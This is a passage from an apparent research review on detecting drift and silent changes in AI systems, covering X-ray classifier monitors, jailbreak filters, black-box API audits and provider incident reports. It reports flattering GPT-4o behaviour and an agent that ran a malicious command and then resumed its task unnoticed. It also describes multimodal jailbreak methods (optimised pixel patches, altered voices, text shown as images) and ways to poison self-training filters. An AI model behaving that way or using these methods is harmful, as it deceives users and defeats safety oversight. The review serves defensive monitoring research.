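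The number of windows also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, and all the later windows belong to a single event. Most of the 234 earlier windows fall in the months of 2019 that supplied the training and reference data, so they are weak evidence about false alarms in normal use.

Merkow and colleagues then calculated the share of windows in which the classifier's ROC-AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference value. The table shows the results.

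| Finding | Drift score below 10 | Drift score 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid in the lung (edema) | 85% | 81% |
| Fluid around the lung | 100% | 89% |
| Air around the lung | 100% | 100% |

When the score was high, accuracy was usually outside the normal range, but not always below it. Accuracy on enlarged hearts fell sharply and stayed low, while accuracy on lung opacity improved from May 2020. Merkow and colleagues call the score a sensitive but not specific indicator of changes in performance. Its sensitivity is also limited, since accuracy on enlarged hearts was outside the normal range in 29% of windows with a low score.

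The metadata contained a likely explanation for the enlarged hearts. In some X-rays the beam passes from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger. The share of these images rose from under 20% to over 40% by the middle of 2020. Merkow and colleagues date this change to around June, but accuracy had started to fall in March, so the change may explain only part of the drop.

Broken down by location, the score rose and stayed high in the emergency room, but an outpatient operating room produced no X-rays for 50 days and then resumed without lasting drift.

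Merkow and colleagues also repeated Kore and colleagues' MMD test on their own data. Its p-value regularly fell below 0.05 when nothing substantial had changed. They prefer to measure the size of a shift rather than its statistical significance.

Finally, Merkow and colleagues replaced the reference data with X-rays from the last three months of 2020, and the score returned to its normal range. This changed only the monitor's definition of normal and made the classifier no better at recognising enlarged hearts, although they describe it as restoring the model's stability. They recommend an audit, and any necessary repairs, before such a reset. A hospital that skipped the audit would stop the alarm without fixing the fault that triggered it.

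### Monitoring several hospitals together

Patient records usually cannot leave a hospital, which makes it hard to compare drift across sites. A federated monitor processes the data at each hospital and shares only summary results. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, using two commercial X-ray tools at two British NHS trusts. They simulated live use with 898 stored X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company whose platform they tested.

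The platform could run at both sites, but the study provides little evidence about whether it can detect drift. The researchers selected the X-rays to include enough patients of each sex, age group and season, so the stream did not reproduce the hospitals' usual mix of patients. The input monitor flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site as outliers, most of which had visible problems such as poor positioning. But Luis and colleagues set the limit close to the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so nearly a tenth of them would exceed it whether or not anything had drifted.

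The researchers monitored the tools' outputs with cumulative sum charts, which adjusted for patients' age and sex and were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of each finding. One tool's outputs triggered alarms for three findings and the other's for one. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts, so some or all of these alarms may be due to chance.

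The second site has no results for inputs or outputs because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers tried to extract them. Luis and colleagues recommend longer storage and automatic extraction. Without stored data, a hospital cannot investigate an old alarm or replay the period with a better monitor.

Four doctors or radiographers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's answers for 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI did not rise at the first site, but at the second it rose from about 70% to just over 80%. This could be automation bias, in which people stop checking a machine's answers, or the readers may have learned when the AI was right. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent diagnoses. The readers also differed between sites. Those at the first were experienced radiographers working in dedicated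 sessions, and those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted the work around their clinical duties.

All of these monitors tracked classifiers that take only images as input, so the results do not show how well such a score would work for a chatbot that takes an X-ray together with a typed question. "Multi-modal" in *CheXstray* refers to the mix of metadata, images and outputs that the monitor uses.

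### Ten months of chatbot attacks

Chatbot filters face drift that users cause deliberately by inventing and sharing new jailbreaks. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They focused on universal jailbreaks, text that a user can wrap around any harmful question.

The harmless requests came from the logs of a public chatbot, but most of the attacks are an approximate reconstruction of what attackers might have sent. About 3,000 of the attacks come from 76 jailbreaks on a website where visitors voted for the ones that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten of these jailbreaks at random, favouring those with many votes or fast-rising votes, and later gave each a different harmful question. They introduced each jailbreak only on the day its votes peaked, so the reconstruction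 leaves out its earlier time on the site. Most of the other attacks came from internet forums.

They trained a filter, based on a language model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of labelled requests. Left unchanged, the filter missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then tried self-training, in which the filter supplies its own labels:

1. The current filter labels every request that arrives during the week.
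2. The operator adds those requests and labels to the training data, without checking them.
3. The operator trains a new filter on all the data collected so far and uses it for the following week.

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, weekly self-training cut the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%, or from roughly 150 missed attacks to 10 in this collection. Retraining with correct human labels did no better. Piet and colleagues attribute the success to slow drift. New jailbreaks looked enough like old ones for the filter to label them correctly, and training on those labels helped it recognize the next variation. The small number of templates probably helped too, since each of the 76 jailbreaks appeared about 40 times on average.

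Attacks were also unusually common, at about one request in six. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a filter with the same error rates would raise about as many false alarms as correct ones.

### When a filter learns from its own mistakes

Self-training can also make a filter worse. Suppose a new kind of jailbreak appears 100 times in a week and the filter flags ten of them. The next version learns from 90 jailbreaks labelled "harmless" and ten labelled "harmful", so it may let even more through. The operator would not notice from the filter's own labels, because they count the missed jailbreaks as harmless.

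Piet and colleagues found several settings in which self-training did not help. The table shows the share of attacks missed at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Setting | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Same, but using only the most uncertain half of the data | 2.0% | 2.2% | not reported |
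| Same, but with most of the model frozen | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |

Piet and colleagues ran most of these variations only once, and the margin of error for the filter they never retrained was 2 percentage points, so the small differences between the first two columns of results may be noise. The gap between the filter's own labels and human labels is much clearer. When the filter started with a week of labels, correct labels still reduced misses to 0.2%, so the data contained the necessary information and the filter's labels were the problem.

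The result for uncertain cases shows a risk in selecting them to save computing, because the filter is most likely to mislabel the cases it is least sure about. Confident cases appear to keep the training data accurate.

### Detecting an attack by what it does

Piet and colleagues designed a second monitor for attacks that look like nothing in the training data. It tests whether a suspicious piece of text can make a model answer other harmful questions:

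1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer, and the monitor continues only if that answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the text around it.
3. The monitor inserts ten other questions into the same text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classes the text as a jailbreak.

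Counting the kinds of harm in the model's answers helps exclude false alarms, because a universal jailbreak produces a different kind for each question the monitor inserts. A long violent story may produce a violent answer to every question, but this counts as only one kind of harm.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, this monitor caught 95.9% of the attacks that had produced a harmful answer, compared with 99.8% of all attacks for the self-trained filter. But the monitor did much better on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the collection, catching 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks, compared with 14% and 10% for the self-trained filter.

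The behaviour-based monitor cannot replace the filter, because it acts only after the chatbot has produced a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks for human analysts, who could add them to the filter's training data. The filter would then have labels that don't come from its own predictions. Simply combining the two raised the share of attacks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%.

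### Reactions that are missing from the records

The requests in a replay are fixed, whereas on a live service someone whose jailbreak fails can reword it and try again until it passes. The records from 2023 include attackers' reactions to the defences of that time, but not to the filter from Piet and colleagues, who explicitly assume that attackers do not adapt to it. An attacker who knew about the self-training could even send many borderline requests to teach the filter the wrong labels. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* argues that operators should also test batches of prompts, because repeated attempts can defeat filters that judge one prompt at a time.

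Doctors also react to an AI's answers. In the replays from Trillium and Massachusetts General, the radiologists had written their reports without seeing the AI's answers, so the reports provided an independent check. In live use, a radiologist who sees the AI's answer may follow it. If the hospital then uses the report as the right answer, the AI will appear to have become more accurate. This matters when interpreting the rising agreement at one of Luis and colleagues' sites. If the AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there is no such check. For that case, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the images that the AI called normal.

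Tests on stored data can also overstate a model's accuracy. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.8 on stored images from July 2020 but 0.70 in live use at 12 hospitals in Minnesota. Drift may explain the drop, but another possible reason is that the live test excluded patients already known to have COVID-19. Sun and colleagues found no significant drift over the first 19 weeks of use. However, their estimates for shorter periods had margins of error of up to 0.09, so they could have missed a modest decline.

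Other faults occur before an image reaches the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. One algorithm, which maps nerve fibres in brain scans, stopped receiving images after someone changed the text label that the routing software used to recognise them. A replay that feeds stored scans straight into the algorithm would have shown it working normally. Cook and colleagues discovered the fault because the algorithm's weekly scan count had dropped to zero.

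## Observation of live AI services

A tester can check whether a commercial service has changed by sending it the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers. This is the opposite of a replay, in which researchers usually run changing inputs through a fixed model. Since the tester's prompts stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the service. However, the tester sees only what the service returns, and most answers contain some randomness.

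### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American reported this result in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. It tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". On this view, GPT-4 had switched from one guess to the other without losing any ability.

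A revised version of the study included 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The March snapshot had recognised 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, so it was not answering "prime" every time. But the newsletter's composites were harder, because none had a factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the range that Chen and colleagues used have such a factor, and more than half are even. The March snapshot may have recognised the easy composites and guessed on the rest.

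Much of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but the June snapshot gave only a final answer, and GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored only 60%.

The programming results had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June snapshot added formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs were correct, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but software that ran its answers automatically would still have broken.

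GPT-4 also became harder to jailbreak. Chen and colleagues combined 100 sensitive questions with a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. The March snapshot answered 78% of the questions, and the June snapshot answered 31%.

OpenAI had labelled and dated these snapshots, so the study did not detect a silent update. Detecting one requires continuous testing, which is expensive with ordinary benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

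### Model equality testing

Many companies sell access to models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama. A tester can run the original weights and check whether a company's endpoint behaves the same way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs for the model to continue.
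2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from the original model.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token or character.
4. Use these counts as the kernel in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. Compare the result with its usual range when both samples come from the original model.

For example, "the cat sat down" and "the cat ran off" match in two of four word positions. If the endpoint serves the original model, its answers should match the original model's answers about as often as the original model's answers match one another.

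In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the choice of words. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies for less than $1 per audit. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as the original, so ordinary rounding would not count as a fault. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

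A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On programming problems, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart because both failed almost every problem, but in different ways.

Harmless technical differences can also make an endpoint fail a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test rejected one Mistral endpoint every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. The missing space shifted every later character by one position, so the answers no longer lined up. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances even between copies of the same model at a reputable host, and attributes them to differences in serving software.

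The evidence on compressed models is mixed. Gao and colleagues usually detected 8-bit versions, but Zhu and colleagues rarely did. Zhu and colleagues used fewer answers per test (100 rather than 250), shorter answers and less random sampling, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also reports statistical power below 20% for compressed versions of smaller models.

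Zhu and colleagues propose a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. It ranks the answer among 100 answers from a local copy of the model, scoring each by how unexpected its words are. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely. The prompts resemble ordinary conversations, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and send those requests to the genuine model. But the test also did not reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

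Both tests need a trustworthy original for comparison. An outsider testing a closed model can only compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This may reveal a change, but it cannot show that the first answers came from the version the provider had tested.

### Log-probability tracking

Before choosing a token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These log probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token. Suppose an update lowers the probability of the answer "Hello" from 60% to 57%. Someone who only counts answers needs about 4,000 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The log probability shows the change directly, falling from −0.51 to −0.56.

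Chauvin and colleagues use this information as follows:

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with log probabilities.
2. Repeat the request over time to collect an old sample and a new one.
3. Average each token's log probability within each sample. If a response does not list a token, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Calculate the absolute difference between the old and new averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
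5. Use random shuffling to check whether chance alone could explain a difference this large. If not, conclude that the service has changed.

The statistic in step 4 is

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where m is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new averages for token i. If three tokens had averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 and now have −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2.

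Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so checking for identical values would not work. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the other requests can slightly affect the result. Successive requests may also reach different hardware. The shuffling shows how large a difference these fluctuations can produce.

Chauvin and colleagues created the TinyChange benchmark to compare monitoring methods. They made 58 variants of each of five open models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, by training the model slightly further, removing weights or adding noise. In the table, a higher ROC-AUC means a method separates modified models from unmodified ones more reliably.

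| Method | ROC-AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, but log-probability tracking was clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were removed, and model equality testing only at 50%. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA training, which adds a small set of adjustable parameters and changes the model much less than full training does.

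The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one response per prompt each hour. For log-probability tracking, $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, so a new sample of ten responses takes ten hours to collect. Collecting ten responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers, sending hourly requests for more than four months. They compared neighbouring windows of 24 responses and recorded a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

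The true number of changes is unknown. The strict rule reduces false alarms but can miss small changes, and comparing neighbouring windows can miss gradual ones. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. At least one alarm probably reflected only a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

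The main limitation is access. OpenRouter connects users to models from many providers, but only 23% of its endpoints that responded (164 of 710) returned log probabilities. Providers can also block the cheapest version of the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through OpenAI's own endpoint.

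### Prompts with nearly tied answers

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. Suppose the model gives tokens A and B the scores a and b, and no other token comes close. At temperature T,

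P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

If two tokens have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose an update raises token A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, P(A) rises to only 50.25%, which would take an enormous sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. A prompt for which one token clearly scores highest is much less useful at low temperature, because a small update doesn't change which token that is.

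Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations on the server make some prompts behave as if they were tied. Chauvin and colleagues find these prompts by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the usual mix of answers. In each later check, they send every prompt three times and measure how much the mix has changed.

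A single prompt would be a poor monitor because, when a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, all three of its answers agree by chance 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method, a temperature-zero version of model equality testing, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

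Chauvin and colleagues then looked for nearly tied prompts on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. On some of these endpoints, the model had to produce extra reasoning text, which raised the cost. The researchers had tested whether B3IT could detect changes only in a separate, earlier experiment, in which they monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection every day for 23 days.

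Eight of the 53 showed a lasting change, and public records confirm one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began to redirect requests for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. Together AI listed the change in its public log, but a program that kept using the old name would have received answers from a different model. The other seven changes are not directly confirmed, although a similar entry in the log may explain two of them.

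A change counted as lasting only if the answers stayed near their old pattern for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four more. This rule filters out brief fluctuations, but also any real fault that lasts less than four days.

### Behavioural fingerprints

After a change, the old prompts may no longer be nearly tied, so B3IT may need a new search. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by using the same prompts for every model. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and converts each answer into an embedding. The embeddings from one round form a "fingerprint", which the system compares with an earlier one by calculating, for each prompt,

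energy distance = 2 × average distance(old, new) − average distance(old, old′) − average distance(new, new′)

As with MMD, the terms roughly cancel if both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Stability Monitor adds up the results for all prompts and computes a p-value by random shuffling.

The system accumulates evidence over time, so a single unusual fingerprint does not necessarily trigger an alarm. It converts the p-values into e-values, which work like the gambler's wealth in a betting test. When the accumulated evidence passes a set limit, the system records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

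In tests on their own server, Leshin and colleagues replaced the model with one from another family, installed a newer version, quantised a model and switched the serving software. Stability Monitor detected each change at the next hourly fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It recorded only one change per test, but Leshin and colleagues do not give a long-run false alarm rate. All comparisons use the same baseline until the next alarm, so an unusual baseline could make several later p-values look suspicious.

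Results for the model Kimi-K2 varied widely between hosts. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint from one host, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of the model's developer, Moonshot, remained stable. Constant alarms may mean that a host routes requests to different machines, not that it keeps replacing the model. In December, the host Parasail confirmed that it had caused another alarm by moving the model to a different provider's hardware after a machine failed.

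In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler fingerprint to check companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, because models tend to differ in which options they pick most often. Each audit sends five such prompts 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint.

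The researchers tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. In their cost analysis of four models, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more than 99.5% of the time. This result applies to complete substitution with the settings held constant. If a reseller changed the settings, the audit could also reject the genuine model.

### Images and sound

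All of these methods monitored services with text prompts. Gao and colleagues leave image generators to future work, and Leshin and colleagues limit their definition of stability to models that take and return text. Zhu and colleagues included a Llama model that accepts images, but sent it only written conversations. The 2023 study of ChatGPT included a "visual reasoning" task, but presented the coloured grids as lists of numbers.

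A text-only monitor can miss changes that affect only images. If a provider retrained only the projector between the vision encoder and the language model, the system's responses to the letter "x" would stay the same, even if it misread X-rays or had become easier to attack through pictures. A change in how the service resizes images or samples sound could also go unnoticed.

The statistics would need little adaptation. A tester could attach a fixed image to a short question and compare the log probabilities of the first token as before. The tester would first have to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. One image would test only a small part of what the encoder does.

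### Incidents that providers reported

Providers' explanations of incidents help show what outside monitors miss. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents on the social network X that Chauvin and colleagues attribute to modified system prompts. xAI blamed employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. On 14 May, an unauthorised change caused Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours, and xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. In July, an update reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, so tests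 of the model alone would not have revealed it. A monitor that queried only xAI's API would also have missed it if the change affected only the bot on X.

In OpenAI's case, the model itself had changed. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. Users complained over the following weekend, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well in standard evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

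A monitor of writing style might have detected this change. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares two samples of a model's text on features such as vocabulary and emotional tone. But a more positive tone could be an intended improvement, so someone would still have had to read the answers.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A later change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse, and at its peak, during one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ, 2025). Two other faults began in late August. One corrupted some answers from Sonnet and Opus models, and the other affected how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected tokens.

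Users reported worse answers, but their reports seemed contradictory because the faults affected different models and machines. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand and that the faults alone were responsible. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic said that its evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

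Intermittent faults are also difficult for low-cost monitors to detect. At a fault rate of 0.8%, a monitor that sends one request an hour encounters the fault about once every five days. Even at 16%, only about four of 24 daily requests would reach a faulty server. To move the overall average by 1.0, the limit that Chauvin and colleagues used for log-probability tracking, those four responses would have to differ from normal by about 6 on average, which is roughly a 400-fold change in a token's probability. A monitor could instead look for occasional outliers, but it would need enough requests to tell them from ordinary fluctuations.

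### Causes and harm

A provider can use its server logs and software history to investigate a fault. Outsiders usually have only the model's answers, and the same change in them can have several causes. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish model updates from changes in hardware or software. Miao and colleagues can identify the model a reseller has most likely substituted if they already have its fingerprint, but they assume that the reseller has replaced the model rather than altered its settings.

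The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. The GPT-4 snapshots differed greatly in how they answered mathematical questions, yet the later one resisted a common jailbreak better. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing was good at detecting hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safety restrictions. It also rejected the Mistral endpoint in every trial because of a missing space. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would have to send the service harmful requests and check whether it still refused them.

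## Laboratory experiments on attacks through images, sound and video

A model that refuses a typed request may answer the same request when it is presented as a picture or a recording. Researchers measure this weakness by building jailbreaks and counting the harmful answers. Most researchers run open models on their own computers, where they can also inspect and alter the network. A commercial service may run the same model with filters that these experiments leave out.

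### Why each type of input adds to the testing

Developers have done most safety training on text, and it only partly carries over to other inputs. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models harmful images with the same neutral question about the activity shown. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the time when the image depicted a harmful scene, and between 62% and 100% of the time when it contained the harmful request in writing. Every model refused the written requests more often. Pictures can be more ambiguous than sentences, so not every answer was a safety failure, but the models seem to have recognised danger more reliably when they could read it.

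Images and sounds, unlike words, can also be changed by tiny amounts, such as by making a pixel slightly brighter or a voice slightly higher. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that changes in speed, pitch, emotion or accent can get a harmful request past a model even when the words stay the same. *SpeechJBB* (2026) reports weaker refusals when speech mixes languages, including in models that do well on tests of multilingual reasoning. Poor comprehension is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

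Finally, two harmless inputs can have a harmful meaning together. The question "Where can I buy this?" and a news photograph of an illegal weapon are each harmless, but together they form a request for help buying the weapon. A tester with 1,000 images and 1,000 questions can check each one separately in 2,000 tests, but would need a million tests to check every pair.

### Small optimised changes to pixels or sound

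An attacker can calculate which tiny changes to an image or recording would most affect the model's answer. Let s(x) measure how strongly the model leans towards answering a harmful request when it receives image x. For a small change δ,

s(x + δ) − s(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope of s with respect to the i-th number in the image. If no number may change by more than ε, the largest possible rise is ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical effect is only ε √(Σᵢ gᵢ²). For a colour image with 150,528 numbers and slopes of equal size, the calculated change has about √150,528, or 388, times the effect of a random one. A model that tolerates random noise may therefore still fail under a change too faint for a person to notice.

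Calculating the slopes requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can use a similar open model as a stand-in, but its slopes may differ, so the altered image may not work on the real target. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method in audio models to work from 2024 that used changes people could not hear.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed optimised image patches on web pages they controlled and tested five publicly available models and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer). In some of the successful attacks, the agent ran a malicious command and then carried on with the user's original task, so a user who checked only the final result might not have noticed the attack.

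Attackers can also search for inputs that work by trial and error, which requires only sending inputs and reading the answers. Feng and colleagues tested this on ten open audio models, using synthetic speech. They tried several versions of each of 100 harmful requests and counted a success if any version produced a harmful answer. In one test they altered the sound signal, for example its tempo or background noise. In another they altered the speaker's voice, including accent, emotion and age, and sometimes the language. They also tested two defences, a filter called VoiceShield and a standing instruction to be careful. The table gives averages over the ten models.

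| Defence | Harmless requests refused | Plain harmful requests answered | Altered signal | Altered voice | Request placed in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 37.6% |
| VoiceShield | 30.7% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 16.2% |
| Standing instruction | 46.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% |

Some of the increase seen after altering the signal or voice may come from the extra tries rather than the alterations. The successful version may also differ between models, so these rates do not show whether one altered recording would work on several of them.

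Both defences made the models refuse more harmless requests. VoiceShield nearly doubled the share refused but barely reduced the success of attacks that used altered voices. The standing instruction stopped most attacks, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests audio models with harmless requests that sound harmful, also found that safety instructions generally raised refusals.

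### Harmful text shown as an image or spoken

An attacker can also keep the wording of a request and deliver it in another form. FigStep, a method from 2023, shows the model a harmful request as a picture of text, with a harmless typed question. It elicited harmful answers from GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that accepted images, in 36% of attempts. A version that split the text among several pictures raised this to 70%. Such attacks require only the ability to send an image.

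In October 2025, Kumar, Jena and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, tested such simple transformations on seven commercial and open models in *Beyond Text*. Their most striking results came from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 100 requests for each method. Typed requests rarely succeeded, but pictures of the text produced inappropriate answers from Meta's Llama 4 models in up to 75% of cases. Dividing the words among several pictures raised the maximum to 89%. On a broader set of harmful requests, the same two methods reached only 9% and 41%.

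The weapons requests, read in a plain synthetic voice, succeeded in 19% of cases with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% with the audio version of GPT-4o. When Kumar and colleagues added an echo that left the words easy for a person to understand, the rate was 74% for the GPT-4o audio model and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These attacks worked on several models without being tuned to any of them, but their success varied widely. On the weapons requests, the image attacks' highest success rates were between 17% and 24% for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, an open model from China. This contradicts the paper's statement that the best attacks exceeded 70% on every model. Kumar and colleagues also contrast a 0% success rate for typed requests to GPT-4o with 74% for spoken ones, but the two figures come from different versions of the model. Their automated judge was used only to assess whether an answer was inappropriate,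 not whether it would help anyone build a weapon.

Some newer "omni" models accept text, images, sound and video. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) points out that researchers had largely overlooked the simple attack of speaking a known text jailbreak to such models. When Feng and colleagues did this with their ten audio models, the jailbreaks succeeded 17.6% of the time, compared with 7.1% for plain spoken requests. Work on text jailbreaks can therefore also help attackers who use speech.

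Kumar and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence that checks whether a model makes the same safety decision about a recording and its transcript. They warn that aggressive filtering could reject legitimate requests from people with disabilities or uncommon dialects, and that checking everything twice could multiply the computing required.

### Harm divided between inputs

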